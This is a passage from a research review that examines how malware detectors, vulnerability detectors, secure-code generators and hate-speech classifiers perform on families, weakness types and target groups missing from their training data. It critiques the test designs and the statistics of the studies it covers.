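| Static | 95.7% | 96.7% | 81.5% |
| Dynamic | 89.2% | 92.0% | 89.8% |
| Both | 93.4% | 99.1% | 90.8% |

The first column seems to include safe files as well as malware. The second covers only malware, as the unseen test does, but weights rare types such as ransomware the same as common ones. By either measure, the static detector did 14 or 15 points worse on unseen families. The dynamic detector's score hardly changed, and the combined detector's fell by between 3 and 8 points.

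These figures compare two different sets of families, so some of the static detector's drop in performance could come from the unseen families being harder. But the static detector did better than the dynamic one on known families and worse on unseen ones. If the unseen families were harder for detectors in general, both should have done worse on them.

This is likely because byte sequences, the most important static features, work like signatures of particular families. Behaviour is more widely shared. For example, many unrelated families change the same Windows settings so that they start whenever the computer does, and safe programs seldom need to make this change.

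Recall on unseen families also rose as Dambra and colleagues added more training families, whichever features they used. The dynamic detector did worse than the static one on unseen malware when there were few training families, and did better only once there were enough. A tester with a small dataset could therefore have picked the wrong features.

In another experiment, Dambra and colleagues kept all 670 families but made their sizes very uneven, with a single file for 29% of them. Results on known families barely changed, but the static detector's recall on unseen families fell to 65.3%. They attribute the fall to the poorly represented families. However, this version also had fewer malicious files than the balanced one (4,821 compared with 16,611), while the number of safe files stayed the same. The smaller amount of malware could explain part of the fall.

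The unseen test contains no safe files, so it can't measure false alarms. The static detector's precision and recall on known families imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of safe programs. Few users would accept that rate from an antivirus product, and a stricter threshold would probably lower recall on new families.

### How little one family proves

*Neurlux* (2019) presents a neural network that reads sandbox reports as if they were ordinary documents. When Jindal, Salls and colleagues removed one malware family from the training data and retrained the network, it detected all 346 of the files they had removed.

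If those files are a random sample of the family, the true recall on that family is probably at least 98.9%. But the experiment tested only one new family. If success means catching every file in a family, one success out of one is compatible with a true success rate on new families anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

Jindal and colleagues may not have withheld a whole family. The label they removed, Trojan.Viz.Gen.1, is an antivirus product's name for a detection, and "Gen" usually stands for "generic". In their list of the largest families, they count Win32.Virtob.Gen.12 and Win32.Virtob.Gen.12.Dam as separate families, though both names refer to Virtob. Relatives of the withheld files could likewise have stayed in the training data under another label.

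Testing on a single family can give a misleading result, as *Phantomware* (2026) shows with tests on 57 families. For each family in turn, the training data included only five of its files, along with about 44,500 malicious files from the other families, and the test used its ten most recent files. MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, detected all ten files for 34 families and missed between one and nine for the remaining 23. A researcher who had tested only one family, picked at random, would have had a 60% chance of reporting a perfect score. Because the training data included five files from each tested family, this test is easier than one that withholds a family completely.

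The Android detector in *VOLTRON* caught 95.2% of malware from new families, with a false-positive rate of 2.7%, but it missed 7 of its 54 test families entirely. Those seven are presumably small, since missing them barely lowered the overall detection rate, but newly emerged families are usually small too. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) withheld 16 ransomware families and also found that recall varied substantially between them.

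### New families in EMBER2024

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) uses families that appeared after the training period instead of withholding known ones. The dataset has 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. The training set covers 52 weeks from September 2023, and the test set covers the next 12. Seventy-five families, with 2,709 files in total, have at least ten files each in the test set and none in the training set.

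Some of these families may have existed earlier, because the dataset includes only a sample of each week's files. But a family that circulated at a steady rate would have about 43 training files for every ten test files. A family's absence from the training files therefore suggests that it was new, had been much rarer, or had gone by another name.

The team tested a detector built from decision trees on these 2,709 files and 303,000 safe ones. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.8992, compared with 0.9971 on the full test set. The difference can't be attributed to the new families alone, because malware makes up half of the full test set but only 0.9% of the files in the new-family test.

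That alone can greatly lower precision. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 94.48% of the malware in the full test set, and about 99% of its alarms were correct. If it caught new families equally well, it would raise 2,559 correct alarms and 3,030 false ones, for a precision of 46%. The published areas therefore can't show how much of the fall came from the new families, although Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance "clearly degrades" on them.

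A better comparison is with the challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. These files make up 2% of the test when combined with the same safe files. The larger share of malware should raise the area under the curve, but the area was only 0.5722. The new families were therefore much easier to detect than malware that the antivirus products had initially missed.

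To isolate the effect of new families, a tester could draw 2,709 files at random from known families in the test set and combine them with the same 303,000 safe files. Repeating the draw would show how much the area varies by chance. Joyce and colleagues have released the features and the trained detectors, so other researchers could do this without retraining the detectors. They could also report recall on the 75 families at a 1% false-positive rate.

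### Recognising that a family is new

*MOTIF* includes a test of whether outlier detectors, which look for unusual items, can warn an analyst that a malicious file belongs to no known family. The researchers withheld all 131 files that were the only members of their families, along with 297 files from larger families, and fitted three detectors to the rest of the malware. A successful detector would flag the 131 files and pass the 297.

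| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Local outlier factor | 26.5% | 20.6% | 0.232 |
| One-class support vector machine | 23.3% | 38.2% | 0.289 |
| Flag everything | 30.6% | 100% | 0.469 |

The last row isn't in the paper, but it shows how bad these results are. New families make up 30.6% of the test files, so a method with precision below that does worse than picking files at random. The one-class support vector machine found 50 of the 131 files from new families, but it also flagged about 165 (56%) of the 297 files from familiar ones.

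Some families in MOTIF are variants of each other, and others share a packer, a tool that compresses or disguises a program. A file from a new family may therefore look ordinary, while a known family may contain odd files. The test includes only malicious files, so it doesn't show that a detector would miss the new families.

Dambra and colleagues had more encouraging results with a classifier that gives each file a probability of belonging to each of the 670 known families. They measured its uncertainty on a scale from 0, when it puts all the probability on one family, to 1, when it spreads the probability evenly. Uncertainty was clearly higher for files from unseen families. They compared the distributions of scores instead of setting a threshold, so it isn't clear how many new families an analyst could find this way or how many false warnings the analyst would get.

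Newer studies show two ways to misread such tests. The ransomware study gave every withheld file the same label, "zeroday detected", and warns that its perfect scores for the unknown class don't mean the system identified the families. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) turns files into images and tests whether a network trained on 453 families can recognise others by their visual resemblance. It reports no overlap between the training and test families. However, one test family, Agensla, is also known as AgentTesla, so comparing names wouldn't be enough to rule out an overlap.

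### Rules for time-ordered tests

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for testing a malware detector as if it were in use:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file. Otherwise the detector learns from malware that didn't exist yet.
2. In each test period, the safe and malicious files must come from the same dates. If the safe apps are newer, a detector can recognise them by the recent Android functions they call. The training data should follow this rule too.
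3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use. For Android, the team settled on 10%, after finding estimates from 6% to 18.8%.

*TESSERACT* applied the rules to DREBIN, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app's functions call each other. An extended version by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with more apps and also tested DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. In all the time-ordered tests, the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones.

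| Detector | Test period | F1, random ten-fold cross-validation | F1, time-ordered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DREBIN | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Breaking the third rule can hide a failure completely. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on data that was 90% malware. In a time-ordered test, its F1 was 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. Flagging every app as malware would have scored 0.18 and 0.95, respectively.

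A single F1 for several years also hides when the decline happened. The team therefore calculates F1 for each month and summarises the results as the area under time (AUT):

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × the sum, for k = 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Here N is the number of months and f(k) is the score in month k. If F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, AUT is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.7.

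The length of the test can change which detector looks best. In the 2018 study's two-year test, the neural network had an AUT of 0.64 and DREBIN had 0.58, though DREBIN did better in the first few months. In Kan and colleagues' four-year test, DeepDrebin and DREBIN were almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.50. DREBIN's AUT in that test fell from 0.72 in the first year to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. The first few months matter most to a company that retrains its detector every month.

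Kan and colleagues expected Windows malware to change more slowly than Android malware. They trained a Windows detector on three months of files from 2017, and its AUT over the next 21 months was 0.80. Much of the decline in the detector's performance came at the start of 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately put more evasive malware into the 2018 files, so time wasn't the only cause.

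*Better Call Graphs* (2025) also found a large drop on more recent Android data. Average accuracy at identifying the type of malware fell from 74.9% on a random split to 56.4% on a time split. Identifying the type is harder than separating malware from safe apps, so these figures aren't comparable with the F1 scores above.

### What a time split mostly tests

Pendlebury and colleagues object that random cross-validation puts files from nearly every family in training. A time split only partly avoids this, because many of the later files may also come from known families. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) defines a measure for this:

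family overlap = test files whose family also appears in the training data / all test files

Joyce and colleagues' figures for EMBER2024 suggest how high the overlap can be. The 75 new families account for only 2,709 of the 303,000 malicious files in the test set, or 0.9%. That count leaves out new families with fewer than ten files, but all the families that small in the training and test sets, old and new, have at most about 26,000 files between them. Even if all those files came from new families and were in the test set, new families would make up only about 9% of the test malware.

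The true share could be higher, because about 16% of the malicious files in the training and test sets have no family label. New families may well be more common among the unlabelled files, since antivirus companies need time to name them.

When the overlap is high, recall on a time split says very little about new families:

overall recall = overlap × recall on known families + (1 − overlap) × recall on new families

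Suppose 96% of later files belong to known families, and the detector catches 95% of those. Its overall recall is 95% if it also catches 95% of files from new families, and 91.2% if it catches none of them. A tester who saw only the overall figure could easily mistake a complete failure on new families for a slight decline in performance.

In EMBER2024, missing every file from the 75 new families would lower overall recall by less than one percentage point.

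If the training and test families overlap heavily, a large drop on a time split can't come mainly from new families. Known families also change over time. *AndroTruth* (2025) separates later Android malware into families that were in the training data and families that were not. Even for the known families, results at naming each file's family were much worse than in random five-fold cross-validation. *TESSERACT*'s large drops may also come partly from new versions of old families, but we can't tell how much without a count of the family overlap between its training and test apps.

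The remedy is to report results on later files separately for known and new families, along with the overlap. For new families, *AndroTruth* also reports the share of files that a model assigns to its most frequent answer. A high share means the model labels many different new families as one or a few known ones, which is a different failure from spreading them across many known families.

### Can a withheld family stand in for a future one?

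Dambra and colleagues use unseen families as a substitute for future ones. They had too few files per family for a time-ordered test, and argue that their test on unseen families deals with the main bias of cross-validation. The argument for treating a withheld family as a substitute for a future one has four premises:

1. The developers used nothing from the withheld family.
2. The withheld family resembles the rest of the training data about as much as a future family will resemble the malware known when it appears.
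3. Safe software won't change in ways that affect the detector.
4. The authors of future malware won't be better at avoiding this detector than the authors of the withheld family were.

If all four premises hold, and the withheld families are a fair sample of future ones, recall on the withheld families is a reasonable forecast of recall on those future families. The first premise depends on careful test design, but the others depend on how malware and software develop.

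The second premise often fails because malware authors reuse code. Suppose family A appears in 2022 and family B, written in 2024, copies part of it. If a tester withholds A but trains a detector on B, the training data still contains some of A's code. A detector in use in 2022 could not have been trained on B. Dambra and colleagues collected their known and unseen families over the same months, and more than a third of the files from known families were over a year old, so their test could include cases like this.

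The test may also err in the other direction and be slightly too hard. A future family may borrow from any existing malware, including the withheld family, which the real detector will have trained on but the test version hasn't. This matters less when the tester withholds one family out of hundreds than when they withhold a large share of the data.

Training only on files older than the withheld family's first file keeps later copies of its code out of the training data. EMBER2024's time split does this for its 75 new families. But families from early in the collection leave little data to train on. The splits of chosen difficulty described earlier don't exclude later copies of a family's code, because they select families by a detector's recall, regardless of date.

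The third premise is more likely to hold over a few weeks than over several years. Safe Android apps start using new functions as the system changes, and a detector may wrongly flag them. A test that withholds malware families but uses old safe apps won't show these false alarms, so the tester also needs safe files from after the training period.

The fourth premise faces the most serious objection. Dambra and colleagues note that attackers can stay "one step ahead" by choosing attacks that are missing from the training data. Malware writers who created a family in 2021 may have tested it against that year's antivirus products, but they couldn't have tested it against a detector built in 2026. Future malware writers can test against that detector if it is in use or public, and results on a withheld family don't show how they will respond to it.

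The detector did far worse on EMBER2024's challenge set than on new families, which gives some idea of how much evasion could matter. But the researchers chose the challenge files because antivirus products had missed them, so the result doesn't show how often new families will evade detection. Attackers can also release versions of old families that avoid detection. Evasion is a greater concern for a widely used product than for a detector that few attackers have a reason to study.

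These problems make a withheld-family score more likely to overestimate than underestimate future detection rates. The score is more useful for comparing detectors, though the comparison can also mislead if attackers learn to evade one detector more easily than another. The static detector's loss of 14 or 15 points on unseen families is a good reason to add dynamic features, but 90.8% isn't a safe forecast of the share of future attacks the combined detector would catch.

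Researchers could use past data to test whether withheld families are a good substitute for newly emerged ones. With EMBER2024, they could withhold groups of families from the training year, measure recall on them at a 1% false-positive rate, and compare it with recall on the 75 families that appeared later. If recall were 80% on the withheld families and 78% on the new ones, the substitute would have worked well over those 12 weeks. If it were 80% and 50%, testing on withheld families would have led researchers to expect a miss rate of 20% instead of 50%. Repeating the comparison with several cutoff dates would show whether the difference is stable enough to correct for.

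## Results for vulnerability types

Studies of vulnerability types use three kinds of test. In a detection test, the defence labels each piece of code as vulnerable or safe. In a ranking test, it scores a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and should give the vulnerable one the higher score. In a code-generation test, a language model writes a program and the tester checks it for flaws.

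A model that does well on one security task may not do well on another. A detector that scores a vulnerable function 0.9 and its repaired version 0.8 has ranked the pair correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags both as vulnerable. A model can also learn to write safer code without getting better at finding flaws in existing code.

### Writing secure code

*SecPI* trains a language model to think about security before it writes a program. Wang and colleagues collected 1,327 ordinary Python problems whose solutions could contain a weakness. They had another model, DeepSeek R1, list the CWE types that might apply to each problem and then solve it. They then trained QwQ 32B on R1's reasoning and code but left out the instruction to consider security, so that QwQ would learn to do this without being told.

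For the held-out test, they sorted weaknesses into 27 injection-related types and 15 memory-safety types. They trained QwQ on one group and tested it on the other, using tasks from CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program to check whether it works and whether it resists attack. These are the published results, with the change from the untrained model in brackets:

| Measure | Trained on injection, tested on memory safety | Trained on memory safety, tested on injection |
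|---|---|---|
| Programs that work and are secure, as a share of all programs | 73.3% (+8.9) | 89.3% (+24.8) |
| Secure programs, as a share of those that work | 51.3% (+26.0) | 68.8% (+39.3) |

The table must contain an error, because the first measure can't exceed the second. If 8 of 10 programs work and 6 of those are secure, the first measure is 60% and the second is 75%. Swapping the row labels would remove the contradiction, but it would mean that training raised the share of working programs from about 39% to 70% in one direction and from 46% to 77% in the other. In the main experiment, training lowered that share from about 84% to 71%. The paper's abstract also gives a gain of 9.9 points where the table has 8.9. All four changes are positive, so QwQ probably improved on the withheld group, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

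Much of that improvement may not depend on the weaknesses in the training data. Wang and colleagues separately trained QwQ on problems with no security relevance, but still had R1 reason about security as it solved them. The share of working programs that were secure rose by 25.9 percentage points, compared with 30.0 after training on security-related problems. The share of all programs that both worked and were secure rose by 7.6 points, compared with 14.0. QwQ seems to have learned to check for security problems in general, which would help with any type of weakness.

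The withheld types may also have entered through R1's reasoning. Wang and colleagues excluded problems labelled with a withheld weakness, but R1 lists possible weaknesses and rules some out, so its reasoning about an injection problem could still include buffer overflows.

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) adds security advice to a model's prompt without changing the model's weights. The advice comes from 704 known vulnerabilities and their repairs. GPT-4o summarised these into guidelines for each CWE type, and a program trimmed the code to the lines that matter for security. For each new task, RESCUE retrieves the guidelines and example that seem most relevant.

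Shi and Zhang tested it on 94 programming tasks, of which 52 involved vulnerability types in the knowledge base and 42 involved types missing from it. A program passed if it worked and CodeQL, a code-scanning tool, found no flaw.

| Model | Seen types, model alone | Gain from RESCUE | Unseen types, model alone | Gain from RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 68.2% | +9.9 | 49.3% | +0.9 |
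| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% | +20.2 | 44.5% | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.6% | +8.7 | 52.8% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | −1.0 | 39.5% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.1% | +5.8 | 56.4% | +4.3 |
| Mean | 65.1% | +8.7 | 48.5% | +3.9 |

The average gain on unseen types was 3.9 points, a little under half the gain on seen types, even though the models had more room to improve on the unseen ones. But on 42 tasks, 3.9 points is equivalent to fewer than two extra tasks. The five models were also tested on the same tasks, so their gains are not five independent results.

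The seen and unseen tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap between 8.7 and 3.9 doesn't isolate the effect of a type being unseen. Shi and Zhang could measure that effect without any training by deleting a type from the knowledge base and repeating the tasks that involve it.

RESCUE suggests three reasons for the gain on unseen types: some types resemble each other, as the various buffer overflows do; much security advice applies widely; and the retrieved text may remind a model of things it learned in pretraining. A general warning about security might also remind the model of those things, so RESCUE needs the same control as BlueCodeAgent, with guidelines drawn from unrelated types.

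*Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) also reports fewer flaws in generated code for unseen types. However, it trains on 110 CWE types and tests on all 40 in a CodeQL benchmark, without reporting separate results for the types missing from training. If most of the 40 were among the 110, the result is weak evidence of improvement on new types.

### Ranking a flaw above its repair

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tested whether language models contain information about vulnerabilities that doesn't appear in their answers. Wiryadi trained one linear probe for each of five models, using Python functions with four types of weakness: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Each probe scores a piece of code from the model's activations, as Fomin's classifiers did with prompts.

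The test used publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Python programs. For 234 of them, none of the CWE labels matched the four training types. The probes ranked the vulnerable code above its repair in 62% to 69% of these cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. For the 147 vulnerabilities repaired by changing a single function, the range was 61% to 67%.

| Model | Seen types (169 vulnerabilities) | Unseen types (234) | Unseen types, one function changed (147) |
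|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.9% | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.8% | 69.4% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.5% | 61.6% | 60.8% |
| Devstral-Small | 67.1% | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% |

Wiryadi warns against strictly comparing the first and last columns, because the seen set includes repairs that changed several functions. For those repairs, Wiryadi averaged the difference in the probe's scores over all the changed functions, which could make the ranking easier or harder. The middle column also includes such repairs, so it is a better match for the first. These two columns differ by about 5 points on average, and only the two Qwen models show a difference too large to attribute easily to chance.

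Even these two sets of vulnerabilities may differ in difficulty, which only a matched comparison could rule out.

Some of the unseen types may also be closely related to the training types. A vulnerability labelled only as code injection (CWE-94) would count as unseen, although it belongs to the same branch of the CWE as SQL injection. Wiryadi doesn't report results for each type, so these related types could account for much of the success.

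The probes did better than the models' own answers. When asked whether each function was vulnerable, the models gave the same written answer for both halves of 72% to 97% of the single-function pairs. Wiryadi also ranked the two halves of each pair by the probability the model gave to answering "yes". This worked best when the model reasoned first, which ranked 45% to 58% of pairs correctly. Each probe scored higher, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

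To use the probes as detectors, a developer would still need to find a threshold that works on unseen types. The method also may not extend to other languages. In preliminary runs on weakness types found mainly in C and C++, the probes did no better than guessing. Wiryadi leaves open whether the cause was the language, the small amount of data or the weaknesses themselves.

### Detecting unseen types

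The direct tests of detection gave conflicting results. In JavaVulBench, UniXcoder's F1 was about 0.10 lower when whole families of CWE types were missing from training. BlueCodeAgent's rules about 13 weakness types barely changed how many code snippets it judged correctly for the other 14.

*VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports much better results for a language model trained to reason about vulnerabilities. On unseen types, its F1 was 0.719 in Python and 0.776 in C, compared with 0.723 and 0.737 on the full test sets. These comparisons don't adjust for difficulty. The higher score on unseen types in C suggests that those types were easier, and the same could be hiding a real drop in performance on unseen types in Python.

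Comparing versions of the model is more informative because they were tested on the same items. Without the reasoning training, F1 on unseen types was 37.6% lower than on the full test set in Python and 12.9% lower in C. The full model's F1 dropped less, which differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain. Training a model to work through the code may help it with new types, as *SecPI* found for code generation.

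### New projects, dates and repairs

Tests on a withheld weakness type often involve other changes too, such as unfamiliar projects. Ievtushenko and colleagues measured the effect of such changes without withholding any weakness type from training. They collected 8,065 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions, covering seven types of memory and resource weakness.

They shortened functions of more than 1,500 characters to the lines that the repair changed, plus up to eight lines of context, so that the flaw fits within the limited text their models can process. This also makes the task easier than scanning real software, where nobody knows in advance which lines a future repair will change.

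To find new kinds of repair, they grouped the changed lines by their text within each weakness type and withheld some of the groups. A familiar weakness could then appear with an unfamiliar repair. Other test groups contained vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 or code from withheld projects. This table shows how often CodeBERT, a small language model for code, judged both halves of a pair correctly:

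| Test group | Pairs | Both halves correct |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar in all these respects | 398 | 39.5% |
| New repair pattern | 178 | 22.5% |
| Later date | 121 | 19.8% |
| New project | 148 | 18.9% |

Ievtushenko and colleagues compare these figures with the 25% expected from a coin toss for each half, and CodeBERT scored lower than that on all three unfamiliar groups. But the two halves are very similar, so CodeBERT usually labels them the same way and gets only one right. The published accuracy and pair scores imply that this happened in 97 of the 148 pairs from new projects and 91 of the 121 later pairs.

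When CodeBERT gave the two halves of a pair different verdicts, it correctly identified which half was flawed in 24 of 30 later pairs but only 28 of 51 pairs from new projects. It could still tell some newer flaws from their repairs, but its accuracy in unfamiliar projects was close to chance.

The difference came mostly from false alarms. CodeBERT missed about 46% of vulnerable functions in both groups, but it flagged 51% of repaired functions from new projects, compared with 40% of later ones. Ievtushenko and colleagues found that the embeddings of repaired functions from new projects were, on average, closer to those of the vulnerable training code than to those of the repaired training code, which may explain the extra false alarms.

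Accuracy also fell with distance from the training data, from 83.4% for the closest tenth of the test functions to 47.9% for the farthest. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, fell less, from 68.0% to 53.9%, but its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. A user therefore couldn't rely on the model's confidence to tell when its predictions were less accurate.

Ievtushenko and colleagues set the new projects aside first, so that group could also contain recent vulnerabilities and new repair patterns, which may explain part of its drop. They trained each model only once, so small differences between the groups could be due to chance.

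Even so, the results are a serious problem for any test that changes the project as well as withholding a weakness type. The share of fully correct pairs fell by about 20 points on new projects, even with no new weakness type. A tester who changed both could see a similar drop and wrongly blame the new type, so neither the seen nor the unseen version should train on the test projects.

### Familiar types in another dataset

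A detector can also fail on weaknesses it has trained on when the dataset changes. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set, BenchVul, with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 repaired ones for each of the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 275 pairs to be correct. The team also built a training set, TitanVul, by combining seven public datasets and using language models to remove doubtful examples.

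They trained UniXcoder on each dataset, then tested it on held-back items from the same dataset and on BenchVul:

| Training dataset | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on BenchVul | Accuracy on BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| SafeCoder | 71.3% | 71.6% | 67.6% |
| CleanVul | 66.5% | 69.5% | 67.4% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 59.5% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
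| DiverseVul | 58.8% | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% | 73.0% |
| PrimeVul | 54.9% | 64% | 70.6% |

The detector trained on BigVul had the highest score on its own data and the lowest on BenchVul. Unfamiliar weaknesses can't fully explain this gap. Out-of-bounds reads and writes are among the most common types in BigVul, yet the detector's accuracy on BenchVul was no higher than 61% for any type. The programming language doesn't explain the gap either, since BigVul is mostly C and C++ and the detector did little better on the C and C++ part of BenchVul. On that part, it flagged 98.7% of the vulnerable functions, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 88% of the repaired ones.

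Poor labels are a more likely cause. Earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite found that only 25% of BigVul's examples were valid vulnerability fixes, compared with 86% for PrimeVul and about 91% for CleanVul. A detector can score well on bad labels by learning patterns in how they were assigned, but those patterns won't help it on a carefully checked dataset.

TitanVul's high score warrants some caution. Li and colleagues built TitanVul and BenchVul from the same seven public datasets. They removed duplicates between the two, but code from the same projects may remain in both. BenchVul also includes code written by a language model for vulnerability types with too few real examples. When they added code from the same generator to TitanVul, accuracy on BenchVul rose from 76.7% to 87.4%. Some of that gain may come from the trained model learning the generator's style.

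The results for hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) come close to a held-out category test. The combined public data had only 21 examples of this type, so TitanVul can have had very few, and at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 must have been generated. UniXcoder's accuracy on this type was 60% after training on TitanVul, and 83% after the team added generated examples of all 25 types. The 23-point rise is about twice the average gain, which suggests that the added examples of this type helped. The size of that effect is uncertain, because familiarity with the generator's style could matter more for a type whose test examples are mostly generated.

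### Which types help to detect others

*From Generalist to Specialist* (Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on which types transfer. The researchers trained five copies of a small language model for code, each on vulnerable functions of one CWE type and an equal number of safe functions. They then tested all five on the same 1,488 vulnerable functions of many types and 29,559 safe ones.

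They published the number of vulnerable functions of each type that each classifier caught. Dividing by the number in the test set gives its recall on that type:

| Trained on | Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | Buffer errors in general (CWE-119) | Poor input validation (CWE-20) | Use after free (CWE-416) | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-125 | 91% | 39% | 38% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
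| CWE-787 | 63% | 91% | 67% | 46% | at most 18% | 26% |
| CWE-119 | 25% | 35% | 86% | 38% | at most 15% | 16% |
| CWE-20 | 40% | 33% | 36% | 76% | 14% | 13% |
| CWE-416 | 18% | at most 10% | 23% | 18% | 84% | 15% |

A classifier that had learned nothing useful about another vulnerability type would flag it about as often as it flags safe code, so the last column is the baseline. By that standard, training on out-of-bounds writes helped a great deal with out-of-bounds reads. The classifier caught 63% of the reads while flagging 26% of safe functions. Training on reads also helped with writes, though less.

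The four classifiers trained on the other vulnerability types flagged use-after-free code about as often as safe code, or less often. The classifier trained on use after free caught few examples of the other types.

This difference makes sense given how the flaws look in code. A missing check on a position or length, often close to the faulty line, can cause both reads and writes outside a buffer. Use after free depends on the order of events, and the line that frees the memory may be far from the line that uses it. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that short snippets rarely contain enough of this sequence.

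Use after free is also hard to detect when the training data includes it. It had the lowest accuracy of the seven types in their study (54.2%), despite 1,636 training examples, while out-of-bounds writes had the highest (72.2%). UniXcoder trained on TitanVul also performed worst on use after free among 25 types, scoring 58%, compared with 93% for SQL injection. The evidence that detectors need training examples of use after free is fairly strong, but those examples may not be enough.

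The evidence for transfer between buffer errors is weaker than it appears in the table. CWE-119 is the parent of both CWE-125 and CWE-787, and some functions labelled CWE-119 probably contain one of those more specific flaws. Al Atiiq and colleagues also split the functions at random, so code from the same project could appear in both the training and test sets.

It is also unclear whether the classifiers recognise flaws at all. The classifier for use after free caught 84% of its own type, compared with 54.2% accuracy in Ievtushenko and colleagues' study. But its safe examples were mostly unrelated functions, while theirs were repaired versions of the vulnerable ones. The classifier may have learned to spot code that manages memory by hand, and those for buffer errors may have learned to spot code that handles buffers. Repeating the experiment with repaired functions as the safe examples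 would test this.

Wiryadi's probes suggest some transfer from familiar types of injection flaw to others in Python, but without results for each type, it is unclear which ones benefited. The evidence for transfer between injection and memory safety comes only from *SecPI*, where a general habit of considering security could explain most of the gain. For missing authorisation, weak cryptography and many other weaknesses, none of these studies gives a separate result with that type withheld.

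## Results for bias groups and targets of hate speech

A defence developed on unfairness towards one group can detect the same unfairness towards another only if it has learned to recognise unfair treatment. If it has only learned which words for groups tend to appear in unsafe examples, it will miss attacks on other groups and flag harmless mentions of the groups in those examples.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) gives an example of the second error. Perspective, a widely used tool for moderating comments, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the texts it flagged were hateful. One of the harmless texts said that gay people are awesome and that its author was glad to be gay.

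Most of the evidence on transfer between groups comes from studies of hate speech. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) defines hate speech as speech that attacks people, or promotes hatred of them, because of their identity. Some insults are mostly aimed at particular groups. Comparisons with terrorists, for example, are often aimed at Muslims, so a classifier may not learn that the comparison is insulting whichever group it targets.

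In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Gemma-2-9B to mark threats in real posts. Its F1 was 73.8% on other real posts but 56.6% on synthetic posts that combined familiar threats with every target equally often. The model recognised "should be shot" in a post about lesbians but missed it in one about Indigenous Australians, though the second post also reported other people's opinions. When the team instead trained Gemma on a similar number of synthetic posts, its F1 was 76.1% on synthetic posts and 73.0% on real ones. Breaking the link between threats and their usual targets therefore improved detection in unusual combinations, while F1 on real posts was only 0.8 points lower.

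### Training on one group and testing on another

The main early test is *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022). They trained a separate classifier on hate speech against each of ten groups, including women, Jews, Black people and Christians, then tested every classifier on every group. The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model. F1 was often above 70% when the training and test groups matched and below 40% when they didn't.

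Hate speech classifiers often do badly on unfamiliar datasets, and Yin and Zubiaga describe drops of more than 30 points. Yoder and colleagues reduced this problem by taking equal amounts of hate speech for each group from the same four datasets, and they made 30% of the items in every set hateful. Flagging everything would then give an F1 of 46%, so a score below 40% is very poor. Such a score could mean either that the classifier had learned nothing useful or that it only needed a lower threshold, since a classifier with 80% precision and 25% recall would have an F1 of 38%.

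The amount of training data varied much more, from 1,816 items for Christians to 27,960 for women. If the classifier trained on hate against Christians does worse on posts about women than the one trained on hate against women, part of the difference could come from having one fifteenth as much data. On posts about Christians, the classifier trained on hate against women has far more data than the one trained on hate against Christians, so the comparison could understate how much performance suffers when the tested group is missing from the training data.

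Yoder and colleagues doubt that training set size had a large effect, because classifiers with little training data still did well on groups of the same type. Their second experiment, which pooled the groups by type of identity, supports this view. Classifiers trained on race and ethnicity did particularly badly on gender and sexuality. The training set for race and ethnicity had 71,024 items, more than the 63,032 for gender and sexuality, so a shortage of data can't explain that result.

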